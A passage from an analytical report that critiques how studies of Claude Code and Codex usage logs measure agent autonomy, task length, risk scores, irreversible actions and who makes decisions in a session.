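|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
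| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first and third reasons in the left-hand column relate to underspecification, and together they account for almost half of Claude's stops. But this share doesn't measure how many requests were underspecified, because a model that never asked questions would have no such stops even if every request was vague.

The two studies of Claude Code also differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude asked in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their figure for Claude was so much lower than Anthropic's. The studies may differ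 in their users, the period they cover or how they identify questions, so neither rate should be treated as a fixed property of the agent.

### Irreversible actions and scores for risk

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample (about 8,000 of 998,481) were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Such calls were rare, but tasks that include one may not be. If tasks averaged 100 calls, they would average 0.8 irreversible calls each. Those calls could all belong to a few tasks, or four in five tasks could contain one. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so it couldn't tell which was closer to the truth.

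The same sample provided the scores for risk and autonomy described in the opening section, where Claude rated each call from 1 to 10. A 1 for risk meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. For autonomy, a low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and a high score that it was operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels in between, and relied on Claude's general judgement. Averages for groups of similar calls included these:

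| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking automatically whether a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The autonomy score seems to combine two of the frameworks' dimensions. An agent that checks a system every few minutes may work without a human (high independent execution) while following instructions that specify every step (low underspecification). Its score of 8.0 doesn't show which dimension Claude considered more important.

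The risk scores have a different problem, because Anthropic can't always tell whether an action is real. It doesn't know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. An agent makes the same tool call whether it steals a password in a test or a real one, but only the real theft has any effect outside a test.

### Single calls or whole sessions

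Anthropic's two sources have opposite strengths. Its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, covers thousands of customers in many lines of work. But Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it can only analyse individual tool calls. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people overwhelmingly use that product for software work.

The API records therefore contain evidence about the range of work but little about its duration, while the Claude Code records contain evidence about duration but little about range. Suppose both invented agents used the API. The irrigation agent might make three calls a day, or 10,950 in ten years, and nothing in the records would link the first call to the last. The office assistant would make calls about travel, contracts and spreadsheets, but fifty narrow agents, each doing one kind of office work, could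 make the same calls.

The range of work is narrower than one would expect from the number of customers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. An agent that makes 200 calls to edit files counts 200 times as much as one that books a restaurant in a single call.

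Other sets of records involve similar compromises. *TraceLab* (2026) records whole coding-agent sessions, which average more than nine requests, with about 11 tool calls per request. To protect users' privacy, its public version omits the messages and the tools' inputs and outputs but keeps the times and character counts. Researchers can calculate how long each session lasted, but can't read what users asked for. *AgentLogs* (2026) keeps the prompts, the agent's reasoning and the full content of 28 million tool calls. It could support research on goals as well as times, but all its sessions come from software projects on GitHub.

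Records from Codex are the most promising for studying time and breadth together, because people use it for documents, data analysis, recruiting and sales as well as programming. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to sort requests by the result the user wanted, and the same logs contain run times. But they report the mix of tasks and the run times separately, so readers can't tell whether agents run longer on legal work, for example, than on programming. Baumann and colleagues report durations by type of task, but only within software. Turns in which users asked the agent to write or change code lasted 6.3 minutes on average, compared with 3.5 minutes for turns about understanding or testing code.

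Usage records show what people ask an agent to do, which may include tasks it does badly, so a wide mix of requests doesn't prove that the agent has broad capabilities. Requests can also change faster than the agent's abilities. When OpenAI's legal staff moved most of their work from ChatGPT to Codex in the spring of 2026, the range of work in the Codex records grew, whether or not the agent had become better at law.

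### How long the requested work would take a person

Johnston and colleagues also estimated task length, which usage logs don't record. They gave requests to a small model, GPT-5 mini, and asked it how many minutes of active work each would take an experienced human without AI. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

| Users who made at least one request of this length | December 2025 | May 2026 |
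|---|---|---|
| Over 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Over 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the same research, says that people now use Codex for longer work. That is probably true, but these percentages would also rise if people made more requests. Suppose one request in a hundred would take a person more than eight hours. Someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one that long, while someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Occasional overestimates by the model would have the same effect, since one is enough to put a user in the higher group. The share of all requests above each length would better measure how task length is changing.

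To validate the estimates, Johnston and colleagues gave the model 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people and 0.69 with the site's difficulty rating. The model can therefore distinguish easy problems from hard ones reasonably well, but this doesn't show that its times are right, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged. Results on short, self-contained puzzles are also weak evidence that the model can recognise eight hours of office work. OpenAI accordingly describes the thresholds in its summary as directional rather than exact.

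The Codex figures also differ from METR's time horizon in that they describe the work people requested, while METR's measure depends on whether a model succeeds. A user who asks Codex for a week's work and gets something useless still counts. The figures are a reasonable measure of how ambitious users are, but they can't show how long a task Codex can complete.

### Who decides what to do and how to do it

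Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring underspecification in ordinary use. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning decisions (what to do) and execution decisions (how to do it), and labeled each as made by the user or by Claude.

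On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. This split between planning and execution matches Chan and colleagues' definition well and also separates an unstated method from a vague goal. The user has left the method open if Claude makes most of the execution decisions, and has left part of the goal open too if Claude makes most of the planning decisions.

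The logs support this division to some extent. Claude took an average of about 10 actions after each prompt. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A prompt typically led to five actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice and 12 where the user seemed to be an expert, so the length of an agent's chain of actions depends partly on the user.

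Another set of labels describes the kind of work in each session. Anthropic checked these labels against telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had changed some code. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two readers, because telemetry doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because writing a new program and repairing an old one both change code. Telemetry therefore can't show whether the classifier distinguished them correctly.

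Telemetry cannot show who made a decision either. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a stronger model, which agreed with them on most sessions, but two models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic adds that sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

Baumann and colleagues did use human labels for a related question, whether the users in each session were expert nitpickers, vague requesters, people who changed their minds, or none of these. Two people agreed on 71 of 90 sessions (a kappa of 0.66), and the best model matched the final human labels 69% of the time. However, the model's instructions were to choose "vague requester" if a user mostly gave short commands or confirmations. A user who answers "yes" to a detailed plan could therefore get this label even though the plan leaves little undecided.

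The timing of instructions makes such labels even harder to assign. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. An opening prompt may therefore look very underspecified when the user plans to supply the details later, and a complete transcript may look well specified even though the agent had to start without most of the information.

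### Logged, inferred and unobservable quantities

The table sorts the main quantities in these studies by how researchers obtain them.

| Quantity | How researchers get it | What it stands for | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length or active time | Logged | Run time | Well for one interactive run, but poorly for work with long pauses |
| Tool calls per prompt | Logged | Number of steps, one part of goal complexity | Roughly, since it depends on the tools and the user |
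| Automatic approval and interruptions | Logged | Directness of impact | Well for approval in advance, less well for interruptions |
| Server downloads | Logged | Use of tools | Poorly, since they count installations |
| Perception, reasoning or action | Inferred | Directness of impact | Fairly well for the tool, but without any record of approval |
| General-purpose or narrow-purpose | Inferred | Capability breadth | Poorly, since it describes access and raters often disagree |
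| Kind of work requested | Inferred | Capability breadth | Partly, since it shows demand rather than success |
| Human involvement in a call | Inferred | Directness of impact | As an upper limit on involvement |
| Human time for a request | Inferred | Task length | Well enough to rank requests, but not to time them |
| Who made each decision | Inferred | Underspecification | Closely in meaning, but with little independent validation |
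| Autonomy from 1 to 10 | Inferred | Independent execution and underspecification together | Only for comparing groups of calls |
| When the outcomes that matter to the agent end | Not observable | Temporal reach | |
| Everything the agent's goal covers | Not observable | Goal breadth | |
| Success at tasks nobody has requested | Not observable | Capability breadth | |

An inferred quantity can be a better proxy than a logged one. Downloads are easy to count accurately, but the count is only loosely related to what agents do. The division of decisions is much closer to the property that Chan and colleagues describe, although a model has to infer it from a transcript.

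Researchers could move part of the last group into the inferred group by using a classifier to extract the scope and end date of goals from the prompts in complete logs. People could easily check each answer by reading a sentence. But this method would capture only the scope and end date of the assigned goal, and only when the prompt states them.

The agent's goal is harder to infer, because the two watering agents would leave identical logs on most days. Their logs might differ in a dry spring, but they wouldn't show what either agent would have done under a different forecast.

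Usage records have the same gap for breadth of capability. If nobody has ever asked the office assistant to translate a contract into Hungarian, its log doesn't show whether it can. A tester could find out in a few minutes by giving it one to translate.
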